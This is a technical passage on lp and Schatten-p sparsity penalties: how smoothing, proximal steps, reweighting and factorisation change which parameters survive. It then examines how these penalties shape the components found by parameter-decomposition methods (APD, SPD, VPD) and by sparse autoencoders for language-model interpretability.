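A small test shows what each rule does to a gradient that was never in danger. Take the identity matrix, compute its SVD with U = V = I, multiply the factors back together, and let the loss be the sum of c_ij times entry (i, j) of the result. The decomposition has changed nothing, so the correct gradient is simply the matrix C. In exact arithmetic, the rules return:

| Repair | Gradient returned | When it changes a correct gradient |
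|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | Diagonal of C only | At ties, or when the gap term overflows |
| Clipping | Diagonal of C only | Whenever the gap term exceeds the limit |
| Taylor | Diagonal of C only | Always, and most when two values have a ratio near 1 |
| Pseudoinverse rule, as published | All of C | At ties, if the loss treats U and V differently or shrinks the values |
| Pseudo-gradient | Diagonal and antisymmetric part of C | At ties; with ε above zero, also near ties and for small values |

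Only the published pseudoinverse rule passes, and only because of its error; the correct pseudoinverse would return the same incomplete gradient as the pseudo-gradient. Code that only needs U·diag(h(s))·V^T should therefore use the two-factor formula, which returns all of C, and keep these repairs for losses that depend on the singular vectors themselves.

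## Choosing a method and testing whether the result depends on it

The choice of method can decide the support even in a problem with one variable. Take the objective

½(x − 0.3)^2 + 0.1·|x|^0.5.

Without the penalty, the minimum would be at x = 0.3. The penalized objective has a global minimum of 0.045 at x = 0 and a local minimum of 0.0496 at x = 0.183. A local maximum of 0.0538 at x = 0.036 separates them.

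### One problem, nine runs

Every row below uses p = 0.5 and λ = 0.1. The smoothed runs use a learning rate low enough for them to settle. Plain gradient descent treats the penalty's gradient as 0 at exactly zero.

| Method | Result from x = 0.3 | Result from x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, learning rate 0.1 | 0.183 | 0.183 |
| Reweighted l1, ε = 0.001 | 0.184 | 0 |
| p-norm weight decay, learning rate 0.1 | 0.183 | 0 |
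| Four equal factors | 0.183 | 0 |
| Exact proximal steps of size 0.1 | 0.183 | 0 |
| Exact proximal steps of size 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Root form, ε = 0.1 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| Root form, ε = 0.01 | 0.184 | 0.0092 |
| Root form, ε = 0.001 | 0.183 | 0.000195 |

Starting from 0.3, most methods move downhill and stop at the first minimum they reach. A proximal step of size 1 finds the global minimum, which is at zero, because the data term has curvature 1 and the step therefore minimizes the whole objective. A smaller step keeps x closer to its current value. From 0.3, proximal steps larger than about 0.78 end at zero, and smaller ones end at 0.183.

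Most methods that start at zero stay there, which happens to be the right answer here. Plain gradient descent instead jumps back and forth across zero, lands beyond the barrier at 0.068 on its tenth step, and then climbs to 0.183. With factorised parameters, the result depends on the starting factors as well as the starting value of x. Unequal factors of 1, 1, 1 and 0 also give x = 0 at the start, but x ends at 0.183.

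Smoothing with ε = 0.1 leaves only one minimum, at 0.206. The original objective at that point is 0.0498, which is higher than at either of its own minima. A second minimum near zero appears only when ε falls below about 0.012, so continuation from a larger ε always ends at 0.183 in this problem. The same strategy found the better minimum in the earlier example, where the data value was 10.

The last run in the table ends at 0.000195, which counts as zero under a threshold of 0.001 but not under one of 0.0001. Setting that value to exactly zero lowers the original objective from 0.0463 to 0.045.

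Replacing 0.3 with a general data value t shows how far the methods disagree. Each run has a cut-off, and x ends clearly away from zero only if t exceeds it:

| Run | Cut-off for t |
|---|---|
| Small, stable steps starting at x = t | 0.26 |
| Global minimum | 0.32 |
| Proximal steps of size 0.1 starting at 0 | 0.70 |
| Root form with ε = 0.001 starting at 0 | 0.98 |
| p-norm weight decay starting at 0 | None, because x never moves |

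A paper could describe all of these runs as "an lp penalty with p = 0.5 and λ = 0.1". In a model with many parameters, any parameter with a data value between 0.26 and 0.98 may or may not enter the support, depending on the starting point, the step size and ε. Correlation between parameters adds to the uncertainty, because each parameter's data value then depends on which others remain in the support.

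### Which method to use

| Method | Exact zeros | Optimiser | Vector or matrix | Scale and cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root-form smoothing | No | Any, but a small ε needs a small learning rate | Both | Any size for vectors; one SVD per step for matrices | ε affects which entries survive |
| Reweighting with full solves | Yes with l1 weights, no with squared weights | A solver for each round | Both | Regressions and matrix recovery; several solves | Early zeros become permanent |
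| Exact proximal step | Yes | Gradient descent, or Adam with rescaled steps | Both, but Adam's rescaling breaks the SVD rule | Any size for vectors; one SVD per step for matrices | The learning rate affects the support |
| p-norm weight decay | Nearly: values fall below 10^−13 | Gradient descent or Adam, which changes the effective λ | Vectors | Any size; almost no extra cost | Weights that start at zero stay there |
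| Factorised parameters | No, so a cut-off is needed | Gradient descent; p = 2/K fails under AdamW | Both, without an SVD in training | Large networks; up to K times the parameters | Small weights barely respond to the data |

For a network trained with Adam that must end with some weights at exactly zero, p-norm weight decay is the easiest method to add. The rescaled proximal step takes more code but stays closer to the stated objective. For large matrices, factorisation avoids an SVD at every step, though measuring the final rank still requires one. Smoothing is suitable when small values are good enough or a later step will delete them.

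SCAD and MCP, which have bounded slopes, are worth considering when the recovered support must not depend on the initialization. *Support recovery without incoherence* (2014) proves that, for a class of penalties that includes both, every stationary point recovers the true support with high probability, provided the data meet certain conditions and the true nonzero entries are large enough. No such theorem can hold for the lp penalty with p < 1, because the all-zero vector is always a local minimum. *Gradient descent with nonconvex constraints* (2017) covers SCAD, MCP and a log penalty but excludes the lp penalty with p < 1 because its slope is infinite at zero.

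In any of these cases, a useful control is to train with an l1 penalty and then refit the surviving parameters. If this finds the same support as a penalty with a power below one, the lower power has added little except more settings to check.

### Vary epsilon, p and the seed

No efficient test can confirm in general that a support is the best one. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2011) prove in *Complexity of Unconstrained L2-Lp Minimization* that finding the global minimum is strongly NP-hard for every p below one, so no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time unless a widely believed conjecture is false. The problem is still strongly NP-hard when the penalty is smoothed with a fixed ε. A user can, however, test whether the support changes with settings that should not matter.

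The result can depend on the starting value of ε. In *Relating ℓp regularization and reweighted ℓ1 regularization*, Wang, Zeng and Wang (2019) used reweighted l1 with p = 0.5 to try to recover synthetic signals with 64 nonzero entries out of 512, or 256 out of 2,048. Every run started from the zero vector and lowered ε as it went. Runs with larger starting values of ε, within the range 0.001 to 0.1, found the correct support more often. When ε started at 0.001, none of the 1,000 problems of either size ended with the correct support.

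Much of this comes from the weights. With λ = 0.05, an entry can leave zero at the first step only if its data slope exceeds 0.79 when ε = 0.001, or 0.08 when ε = 0.1. The planted entries all had size 1, so their data slopes start at around 1, but interference from the other entries pushes many of these slopes below 0.79.

In 98% of the problems, the support stopped changing before the run was half over, so a sweep over ε can use shorter runs on problems like these. Candès and colleagues suggest an ε of about 10% of the standard deviation of the nonzero entries, which is a reasonable center for the sweep. Testing values ten times larger and ten times smaller shows whether the support depends on ε.

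Wang and colleagues also suggest giving each entry its own ε and lowering it only while that entry is nonzero. With this rule, all of their problems met the stopping criterion within 500 rounds, whereas about 6% did not when every ε shrank at the same rate.

A sweep over p needs more care because p also changes the penalty's strength. Griffin (2022), in *Improved Pathwise Coordinate Descent for Power Penalties*, points out that lowering p at a fixed λ can make zero entries nonzero again. With λ = 1, the one-variable problem zeroes data values up to 1.5 at p = 0.5, but only those up to 1.43 at p = 0.05. With λ = 0.1, the same change in p raises the cutoff from 0.32 to 0.44.

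Griffin's solution is to set λ = ω^(2−p)/p and hold ω fixed. In the one-variable problem, an entry that is zero at one power then stays zero at every lower power. This makes the sweep easier to read, but the penalty's strength still changes. Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.1 raises λ from 0.1 to 0.22 and the cut-off from 0.32 to 0.66. A better way to compare the powers themselves is to retune λ until each run keeps the same number of nonzero entries, then compare the fit and the overlap between the supports.

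The random seed can change the result because networks have many local minima even without an lp penalty. In one large example, sparse autoencoders that differed only in their seed shared just 30% of their features (Paulo and Belrose, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*).

A useful measure of stability is the share of other runs in which each part reappears. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) computed it from 96 runs and counted two directions as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Most users don't have the compute for 96 runs. For a part whose true reappearance rate is 50%, the standard error is 22 percentage points with five comparison runs and 5 points with 95. A few runs can therefore show that a result is unstable, but they are not enough to rank its parts by stability.

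Parts that don't reappear individually may still span the same subspace in every run, as Gerasimov and colleagues found for many unstable features. The subspace is then reproducible even though its division into parts is not. Low-rank components need to be checked for this too.

### Start dense and start sparse

The next test is to optimize the same objective twice, once starting with all parts active and gradually raising the penalty, and once starting with few or none active and lowering it.

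In *LassoNet*, Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019) compared the two directions in a network that selects its input variables with an l1 penalty. On a housing data set with 13 real variables and 13 noise variables, going from dense to sparse gave lower test errors, while going from sparse to dense left the network in poor local minima. The starting point can therefore matter at p = 1 too, because the network itself is nonconvex.

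Griffin tested a different dense start on five regression data sets, lowering p in steps from 2 to 0.1 and starting each fit from the previous solution. On two data sets, this reached objectives about as low as starting every fit directly from the p = 2 solution did. On the other three, it reached lower objectives more often. Each comparison covered 100 random orders of updating the variables, which is an easy way to vary the runs when a method has no random seed.

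If a method can't move weights away from zero, as with p-norm weight decay, the sparse start can be a sparse solution from another method. *Analysis of The Ratio of ℓ1 and ℓ2 Norms in Compressed Sensing* (2020) builds a separate start from each entry in the l1 solution's support, so that wrongly selected entries can't lead every run to a wrong solution.

When two starting points lead to different solutions, the user can choose between them by comparing their original lp objectives, which must be computed without smoothing and with the same λ for both runs. The simplest comparison is with the all-zero solution, which Chen and colleagues expect any good method to beat. In the one-variable problem, 0.183 fails this test because its objective is 0.0496, higher than the 0.045 at zero. For a larger model, the user can set one part that differs between the solutions to zero, let the other parts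 adjust, and check whether the objective falls. Minibatch noise can hide small differences, so both measurements should use the same data.

### Count at several thresholds

A plot of the number of entries above the counting threshold, as the threshold rises from perhaps 10^−8 to the size of typical weights, shows whether the count is a reliable measure of sparsity. A long flat stretch means a clear gap separates the small values from the large ones. If the count falls steadily instead, the reported sparsity depends mostly on the chosen threshold. Xu and colleagues count entries below several thresholds for this reason, and they expect a good method to look sparse at all of them.

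In simple problems, the threshold can come from theory. The curvature bound on nonzero entries rules out any local minimum of the one-variable problem between 0 and 0.0855. The result of 0.000195 is therefore a product of smoothing, and both it and 0.0092 should count as zero.

The next step is to measure the loss again with the small entries deleted. Xu and colleagues prove that deleting entries smaller than τ from a vector of d entries raises the loss by at most L√d·τ, where L is an upper bound on how fast the loss can change. For a million weights and τ = 0.0001, the bound is 0.1·L, so tiny weights can matter when there are many of them.

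### Refit without the penalty

Refitting means holding the zero parameters at zero, removing the penalty and retraining the rest. It separates errors caused by shrinkage from errors caused by a wrong support.

Candès and colleagues refit the model on the selected variables in a noisy regression with 256 candidate variables, 8 of them relevant. In one trial, refitting cut the error from 1.46 to 0.57 for the unweighted method and from 1.25 to 0.29 for the reweighted one. Before the refit, shrinkage masked most of the difference between the two sets of selected variables. Over 5,000 trials, the unweighted method selected an average of 3.25 irrelevant variables and the reweighted one 0.50, while both found about 7.8 of the 8 relevant ones.

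A good refit doesn't prove that the support is right. In the one-variable problem, refitting the local minimum moves x from 0.183 to 0.3 and brings the data loss to zero, even though the penalised objective is lower at x = 0. Supports of different sizes therefore need to be compared on held-out data. If two methods keep the same number of parameters and perform equally well after refitting, the gap between them before refitting came from shrinkage.

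### Plant a known solution

None of the tests so far can detect an error that every run shares. Detecting one requires data with a known answer, which the user can make by choosing a sparse set of parts and generating data from them. This data should resemble the real problem in size, noise level and correlations, and the method should run with the settings intended for the real data. The user then counts the true parts the method finds and the false ones it adds.

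A low loss cannot replace this score. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features, some common and some rare. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, provide a ready-made benchmark of this kind, with correlated and hierarchical features. They describe it as a lower-bound test, because a method that fails when its assumptions hold by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing is weaker evidence, since real data may break those assumptions.

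### Report the settings

Someone repeating the work needs the following details:

- The exact penalty formula, including constants such as the division by p in Outmezguine and Levi's version.
- The values of p, λ and ε, with any schedule for them.
- The optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, and whether the penalty enters the gradient or acts as a separate step.
- The starting values, the number of seeds, and how often each part reappeared.
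- The counting threshold and the counts at thresholds ten times higher and lower. For ranks, also the SVD routine and the numerical precision.
- The loss as trained, after deleting the small entries, and after refitting.

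## Parameter decomposition: how the penalty shapes the components found

Parameter decomposition splits a trained network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any one input. Between January 2025 and May 2026, overlapping groups of researchers published three versions of the method. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) penalises the components' singular values raised to a power of 0.9 or 1. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) penalises an estimate of each component's importance raised to a power of 1 or 2. Adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) also penalises estimated importance, but lowers the power from 2 to 0.4 during training. Each version also changed other parts of the training, so the penalty can't explain every difference in the results.

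### A Schatten-p penalty in place of the rank

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced APD. Each component has its own full set of weight matrices, and three losses train all the components together:

- The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the target network's weights and the sum of all components.
- The minimality loss compares the target network's output with the output of the k most influential components alone. APD estimates each component's influence, called its attribution, from the gradient of the output.
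- The simplicity loss is the Schatten-p penalty of the active components, summed over their weight matrices.

Ideally, the simplicity loss would count ranks. Braun and colleagues derive it from the number of bits needed to describe the active components. Each active component takes log2(C) bits to identify among C components, plus α bits per unit of rank. Two rank-one matrices that are always active together take 2·log2(C) + 2α bits as separate components but only log2(C) + 2α as one, so they should merge. Two that are rarely active together should stay separate, because merging them would mean describing both whenever either is active.

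A rank count increases by 1 for every extra direction in a component, however small. The Schatten-p penalty depends on the direction's size, so a direction of size 0.1 adds 0.32 at p = 0.5 and only 0.13 at p = 0.9. When p is near one, a component can therefore include a small piece of an unrelated mechanism with little increase in the penalty.

Braun and colleagues used p = 0.9 in three experiments and p = 1 in two, and did find mixed components. One of their target networks computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function, but some components also computed part of a second function. In a version with the neurons spread over two layers, more components represented two functions. When they imposed a hard limit instead of relying on the penalty, forcing every component to have rank one in each layer, no component could fully represent two functions.

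The number of active components also affects how APD divides functions among components. APD spread some functions over several components when an average of 1.28 components were active per input, and more often put two whole functions into one component when the average was 1.

Braun and colleagues remark that the loss weights strongly influenced the results, k somewhat less so, and p only a little. They did not base this on systematic comparisons. If they tried only values of p close to the two they report, one would expect a small effect. In the earlier example of diag(4, 0.01), lowering p from 1 to 0.9 raises the smaller singular value's share of the penalty only from 0.25% to 0.45%.

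### What the factors do to the gradient

An SVD of every component at every step would be slow. APD therefore writes each matrix as a sum of terms u·v^T and penalises the sum of (|u||v|)^p, which is never below the matrix's Schatten-p penalty. If u and v both have length √s, the term has size s, and the slope of its penalty with respect to the length of u is

p·|u|^(p−1)·|v|^p = p·s^(p−1/2).

As noted earlier, it stays bounded near zero only if p is at least one half, and above one half it vanishes. If u instead keeps length one, then v has length s, and the slope with respect to the length of v is p·s^(p−1), as for a singular value penalised directly:

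| Power | Both factors shrink, s = 0.0001 | Both factors shrink, s = 10^−8 | u has length 1, s = 0.0001 | u has length 1, s = 10^−8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | 0.023 | 0.0006 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 5,000 |
| p = 0.1 | 4.0 | 160 | 398 | 1.6 million |

In the one-layer version of the 100-function experiment, Braun and colleagues rescaled every u to length one at each training step, which makes the slope unbounded again. At p = 0.9 the slope grows so slowly that this hardly matters, especially under Adam, which they used. At p = 0.1, the same code would be in the range that produced the jumps and overflows described in earlier sections.

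Braun and colleagues expect that other settings could match this run's performance and stability without the rescaling. The rescaling may have helped because it also strengthens the data gradient. When both factors are short, the data gradient for each shrinks in proportion to √s, but v receives it at full strength when u has length one, so a small term can grow more easily.

The factors scale the penalty's slope and the data slope equally, so they don't change which is larger. For a data slope g and a penalty weight λ, the penalty's slope is larger when s is below (λp/g)^(1/(1−p)). At p = 0.9 the exponent is 10, so this threshold is 0.0003 when g is twice λ and 357 when g is half of λ. APD's penalty therefore acts almost like the nuclear norm: it keeps a direction if its data slope is clearly above λ and removes it otherwise.

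### Shrinkage against faithfulness

The toy model of superposition is a small network that stores more input features than it has hidden dimensions. Each column of its weight matrix represents one feature, so the correct components are known to be the individual columns. Braun and colleagues tested a model with 5 features in 2 dimensions and one with 40 features in 10 dimensions. The average cosine similarity between each column and its best-matching component was 0.998 in the small model and 0.996 in the large one. The components' directions were therefore almost correct, but they had only 89.3% of the correct length in the small model and 93.5% in the large one.

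Braun and colleagues observed that the components still summed to the target weights. The missing part of each column must therefore be in other components.

A calculation shows how the penalty can reward this. Suppose the five columns have length one and point to the corners of a regular pentagon, an arrangement such models often learn. Now move a tenth of one column out of its own component and into the component of a column 144 degrees away:

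| Power | Penalty saved in the column's own component | Penalty added in the other component |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| p = 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.081 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.051 | 0.244 |

The move does not change the sum of the components, so the faithfulness loss stays the same. At p = 1, the power used for the five-feature model, the move lowers the total penalty if both components are active equally often. In that case, only the minimality loss increases, because the shortened component no longer reproduces its column by itself. At p = 0.5, the move would raise the total penalty.

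However, a lower power would not remove all shrinkage. The simplicity loss covers only active components, so at any p it does not penalize weight moved into a component that never becomes active. The 40-feature model had 50 components, so ten were spare.

Braun and colleagues likewise suspect that the minimality and simplicity losses trade off against each other, and that interference between features makes this worse in the toy model. For the network with 100 functions, they attribute much of the shrinkage to k, because on some batches APD had to activate more components than there were features in the input. The two models differ in size and in their loss weights, so the smaller shrinkage at p = 0.9 than at p = 1 is weak evidence about the effect of p.

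### An lp penalty on attributions

The original design of APD penalised the sum of A_c^p over the components, where A_c is the attribution of component c on the current input, instead of using a fixed k. The simplicity loss multiplied each component's Schatten-p penalty by A_c^p, so it penalised inactive components only lightly. In early tests this version worked less well than choosing the top k, "for unknown reasons", and Braun and colleagues did not explore it thoroughly.

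The formula suggests two possible reasons. First, inactive components should have attributions close to zero, where the slope of A_c^p grows without bound if p is below one, so the least important components can produce the largest gradients. Second, the multiplied simplicity loss can reward duplicates. An attribution is proportional to the size of its component, so for a rank-one component of size s the loss is proportional to s^p·s^p, or s^1.8 if both powers are 0.9. Splitting the component into two identical halves then lowers the simplicity loss by 43% and raises the attribution penalty by only 7%. With a large enough weight on simplicity, training would favor the duplicates.

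### Small copies instead of low rank

The online study *Attribution-based parameter decomposition for linear maps* found that APD can lower its penalty without lowering any component's rank. It applied APD to the identity map, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere. When the minimality loss had a small weight, APD spread the map across all components, each small but high-rank. With a large weight, APD reproduced the map well, using the same high-rank components on every input. The study counts this as a success because components that are always active together can be merged into one.

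The small copies incur a low Schatten-p penalty because the penalty grows with a component's size as well as its rank. For a 10 × 10 identity matrix with 20 components, one active component per input and p = 0.9, a single component that holds the whole matrix incurs a penalty of 10 on each input. With twenty identical copies, each a twentieth of the matrix, the penalty on each input is 0.67.

When p is below one, the penalty still gives some incentive for low rank in this case, so the study's conclusion that it gives none is too strong. Twenty rank-one pieces of size 0.5 can also add up to the identity. The incentive is weak at p = 0.9, where the rank-one pieces have a penalty of 0.54, 21% lower than that of the copies. At p = 0.5 it would be 68% lower.

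The study's remedy is to divide by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Shrinking a component then no longer lowers its penalty, which is lowest exactly when the component has rank one. With this change and a small minimality weight, the active components were visibly low-rank and summed to roughly the identity. The minimality loss was still high, so the components were simple but did not reproduce the output. The study considers the change worth examining but does not recommend adopting it.

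Dividing by the norm causes a numerical problem. If halving a matrix leaves the penalty unchanged, the penalty's gradient must double. The gradient therefore grows in proportion to 1/size as a component shrinks, even at p = 1.

The study's advice to add a small ε thus applies both to the new penalty and to APD's factorised form at p = 0.9. In the factorised form, the gradient vanishes as both factors shrink. But the published formula raises the squared product of their lengths to the power p/2, so the gradient is NaN if both factors are exactly zero, as it is for a zero weight.

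### Penalising importance instead of size

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, took the penalty off the weights. SPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents, so it needs no rank penalty. A small network for each subcomponent predicts its causal importance g on the current input, a number between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask

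m = g + (1 − g)·r,

where r is uniform between 0 and 1, and penalises any change in the network's output. A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps its full strength. One with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1, so the output must be right with or without it. The sparsity penalty is the sum of g^p over all subcomponents.

This penalty doesn't shrink the weights, because making a subcomponent smaller does not by itself lower its importance. On the two toy models of superposition, the subcomponents had 99.3% and 101.0% of the correct length. The importances do shrink, but this does little harm, because an importance of 0.95 only means that the mask may fall as low as 0.95. The subcomponent keeps its full size.

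A simple case shows what p does here. Suppose that removing a subcomponent completely raises the output loss by K, and that removing a fraction of it raises the loss by K times the square of that fraction. Averaged over the random masks, the loss is K(1 − g)^2/3. With a penalty weight β, the best importance minimises K(1 − g)^2/3 + β·g^p:

| K divided by β | p = 2 | p = 1 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
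| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

When the penalty's power p is 2, a nearly useless subcomponent keeps a small positive importance, whereas at p = 0.4 importances are closer to all or nothing. The power makes little difference for a subcomponent that matters a great deal.

In SPD, a penalty with a power above one can still produce a sparse decomposition, whereas the same kind of penalty on weights would not. Under a squared penalty on size, splitting a part of size 1 into two halves reduces the penalty from 1 to 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that in SPD the network still needs both halves, so each has an importance near 1 and the penalty rises from 1 to 2. They used p = 1 for the small superposition models and p = 2 for all the others, so the penalty's slope was always finite.

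Importances must be able to reach exactly 0 and 1, so SPD passes the predictions through a hard sigmoid, which clips them to this range. The function has no gradient outside the range, so a subcomponent at 0 could never become active again. SPD therefore uses two leaky versions. The masks use one with a slope of 0.01 below 0, so the output loss can raise an importance that has fallen too far. The penalty uses one with a slope of 0.01 above 1, so it can lower a prediction that is too high.

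The improvement in length may not be due to the new penalty, because SPD also made three other changes. It dropped the fixed k, to which Braun and colleagues had attributed part of the shrinkage, replaced the gradient-based attributions, and trained every subcomponent on every input. The argument that a penalty on importance does not reward shrinking the weights is stronger evidence than the measured lengths.

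The two methods gave different results for one matrix, the one that carries the neurons' output in the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions. APD split it into about 100 parts, one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that are active together on every input, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as a single part of rank 50. They consider APD's result wrong and attribute it to a poor choice of k. Both penalties would favor 100 parts with one active at a time, so the difference probably comes from SPD's random ablations, which test whether the unused parts are really unnecessary.

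The penalty weight mattered in SPD as well. When it was too low, several subcomponents were active for the same function. When it was too high, importances fell far below 1, the output error rose, and the rank-50 part broke into roughly one piece per function. For models whose mechanisms are unknown, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest checking that at least some importances equal 1 on most inputs, and that an identity matrix inserted into the model comes out as one high-rank part.

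### Lowering p to 0.4 in a language model

VPD is the first of the three methods to use a power well below one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, splitting its 24 non-embedding weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one subcomponents. About 10,000 were still in use at the end of training, and an average of 205 had an importance above zero at each text position.

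The power p falls linearly from 2 to 0.4 over 400,000 steps, so it is below one only for the last 150,000. When p crosses one, the learning rate has dropped to about 38% of its starting value, and it ends at 10%. This schedule combines continuation in p with a falling learning rate, the approach recommended in the section on smoothing. As p falls, the penalty's slope at g = 1 drops from 2 to 0.4, and its slope at g = 0.01 rises from 0.02 to 6.3, so the penalty pushes less on important subcomponents and more on marginal ones. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the number of active subcomponents starts high and falls steadily because of this schedule.

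They start at p = 2 because, they write, optimisation was much easier there in the SPD work. The SPD paper reports results only for p = 1 and p = 2, on different models, and states that many values of p should work on its toy problems. For new models, they advise leaving the schedule unchanged and tuning the penalty weight, which they call one of the most sensitive settings. Braun and colleagues had also found the loss weights more important than p.

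An infinite slope at zero does less damage to an importance than to a weight. In the earlier examples, a weight near zero jumped across zero and back. If a step pushes an importance below zero, the hard sigmoid returns exactly 0 and the penalty stops acting. The danger is that a useful subcomponent stays switched off, which the leak counteracts.

In VPD, the penalty's gradient also never reaches the subcomponents' weights. The network that predicts the importances takes only the target model's activations as input, so the penalty trains only that network. Bushnaq and colleagues clip the gradient of the subcomponents' weights at a norm of 0.01. If the penalty contributed to that gradient, a few tiny importances could dominate the clipped gradient and leave little of the data's contribution.

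At an average position, about 38,700 of the 38,912 importances are exactly zero, where the derivative of g^0.4 is infinite. To keep the slope finite, the training code computes |g + ε|^p. The methods appendix describes ε only as a small constant for numerical stability, but at p = 0.4 the steepest slope is about 25 for ε = 0.001 and 6 million for ε = 10^−12, so anyone repeating the work will need the value from the released code.

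### Changes that came with the lower power

VPD adds a second sparsity term that charges more for subcomponents that are active often. For each subcomponent, let s be the sum of |g + ε|^p over all positions in a batch. The combined penalty is then proportional to

s + 0.5·s·log2(1 + s).

Bushnaq and colleagues added the logarithmic term because some subcomponents did two unrelated jobs. Splitting such a subcomponent in two lowers the logarithmic term, because each half is active less often, but doesn't lower the ordinary penalty. When they set the term's weight too low, they tended to get fewer subcomponents, with more mixed roles.

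The term also makes the penalty depend on the batch size. Each batch contains 32,768 positions. Raising s by one adds 5.9 to the penalty for a subcomponent that is fully active at 1% of these positions, and 2.1 for one active at a single position. Doubling the batch size increases the 5.9 by about 0.5, so the same loss weights give a slightly stronger penalty.

SPD's leaky sigmoid allowed slightly negative masks, which subtract a subcomponent instead of removing it. VPD keeps the masks at zero or above and applies the leak only in the backward pass, and only when the gradient would raise the importance. This largely eliminated the false splitting that SPD had shown at high penalty weights, so the negative masks had caused much of what looked like the effect of too strong a penalty.

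The prediction loss of a VPD decomposition depends little on the importance threshold for counting a subcomponent as active. The target model has a loss of 2.71. Keeping every subcomponent with an importance above 0 at full strength, and removing the rest, gives 2.94. Raising the threshold to 0.1 gives 2.95, and to 0.5 gives 3.02. Few importances between 0 and 0.1 can therefore matter, as should be the case with a low final power. The number of subcomponents that are ever active is harder to determine, because many have tiny, meaningless importances on some inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues instead rank subcomponents by the logarithm of their average importance, which usually drops sharply between used and unused ones.

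The count of 205 also depends on how strictly training tests whether subcomponents with zero importance can be removed. VPD adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging way to remove them. The KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 when the adversary took 20 search steps and 40.2 when it took 320. Setting every weight matrix to zero gave 67.2. Some combinations of subcomponents with zero importance are therefore essential to the output. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness, because many inactive parts each add a little noise that an adversary can make add up, but they believe that much more robustness is achievable. A stronger adversary during training would probably keep more importances above zero at the same p and penalty weight.

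## Sparse autoencoders: how the penalty shapes the features found

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead splits its activations, the vectors that the model computes for each input. An SAE is a network with one hidden layer, whose units researchers call latents. For an activation vector x, it computes

f = ReLU(W_e·x + b_e) and x̂ = W_d·f + b_d,

where ReLU turns negative values into zero. An SAE usually has many more latents than x has entries, but only a few should be active (above zero) on any one input. Ideally, each latent tracks one feature, meaning one concept that the model represents as a direction. Early SAEs minimised

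‖x − x̂‖²/d + c·Σ f_i,

where d is the number of entries in x. The second term is an l1 penalty, because latents are never negative. Training also has to hold each column of W_d at length one. Otherwise it could halve every latent and double the matching column, which would halve the penalty without changing the output. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of active latents per input.

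### Feature suppression

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, use a single latent to explain why l1 makes reconstructions too small. Suppose x contains one feature of strength g, and the latent already points in the right direction. Its best value a minimises (g − a)²/d + c·a, so

a = g − cd/2.

This is the LASSO's constant shrinkage, applied to activations, and it removes any feature weaker than cd/2.

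SAEs were trained on the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model, with c = 0.002 and d = 512. For these values, the formula subtracts 0.51. The reconstructions averaged 84% to 89% of the length of the original vectors in five of the layers, and 99.5% in the last layer.

Wright and Sharkey then froze the encoder and retrained the decoder without the penalty, adding a scaling factor for each latent. This cut the squared error by 9% and closed 24% of the gap in perplexity between the original model and the model running on reconstructions. With scaling factors alone, the figures were 6% and 16%. Because the frozen encoder kept the same latents active on the same inputs, these gains come from better latent values and decoder directions, and features that the penalty had removed stayed missing.

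Weakly active latents needed the largest scaling factors, as the formula predicts. But frequently active latents also needed larger ones, which the formula does not predict, so a constant subtraction explains only part of the effect.

### From l1 to thresholds

Later methods weaken the pull on strongly active latents or remove it. The table gives the slope of each sparsity term with respect to an active latent f, before multiplication by the penalty weight λ:

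| Method | Term for one latent | f = 0.001 | f = 0.1 | f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | f | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | tanh(4f) | 4.0 | 3.4 | 0.005 |
| p-annealing, at its final p = 0.2 | f^0.2 | 50 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| JumpReLU with a count | 1 if active | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TopK | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

**Tanh.** Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) tested the penalty (A/B)·tanh(B·f), where f is a latent's activation. Its slope at zero is A, the same as an l1 penalty with weight A, and falls toward zero as f grows. At a given L0, the reconstructions preserved more of the model's performance than with l1, often by a wide margin. But many more latents were active very often, some on over 10% of tokens, and these SAEs were much harder to interpret. Varying A and B did not fix this. The test is fairly direct evidence that the shape of the penalty changes the features, because it compared tanh with l1 in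 the same kind of autoencoder.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) uses **p-annealing**, a form of continuation that penalises Σ f_i^p and lowers p during training. It holds p at 1 for 10,000 steps, then lowers it linearly to 0.2. After each change in p, it rescales λ so that the penalty keeps the same value on recent batches. But shrinking every latent by 1% lowers the penalty by about p%, so for the same penalty value, this shrinkage lowers the penalty only a fifth as much at p = 0.2 as at p = 1.

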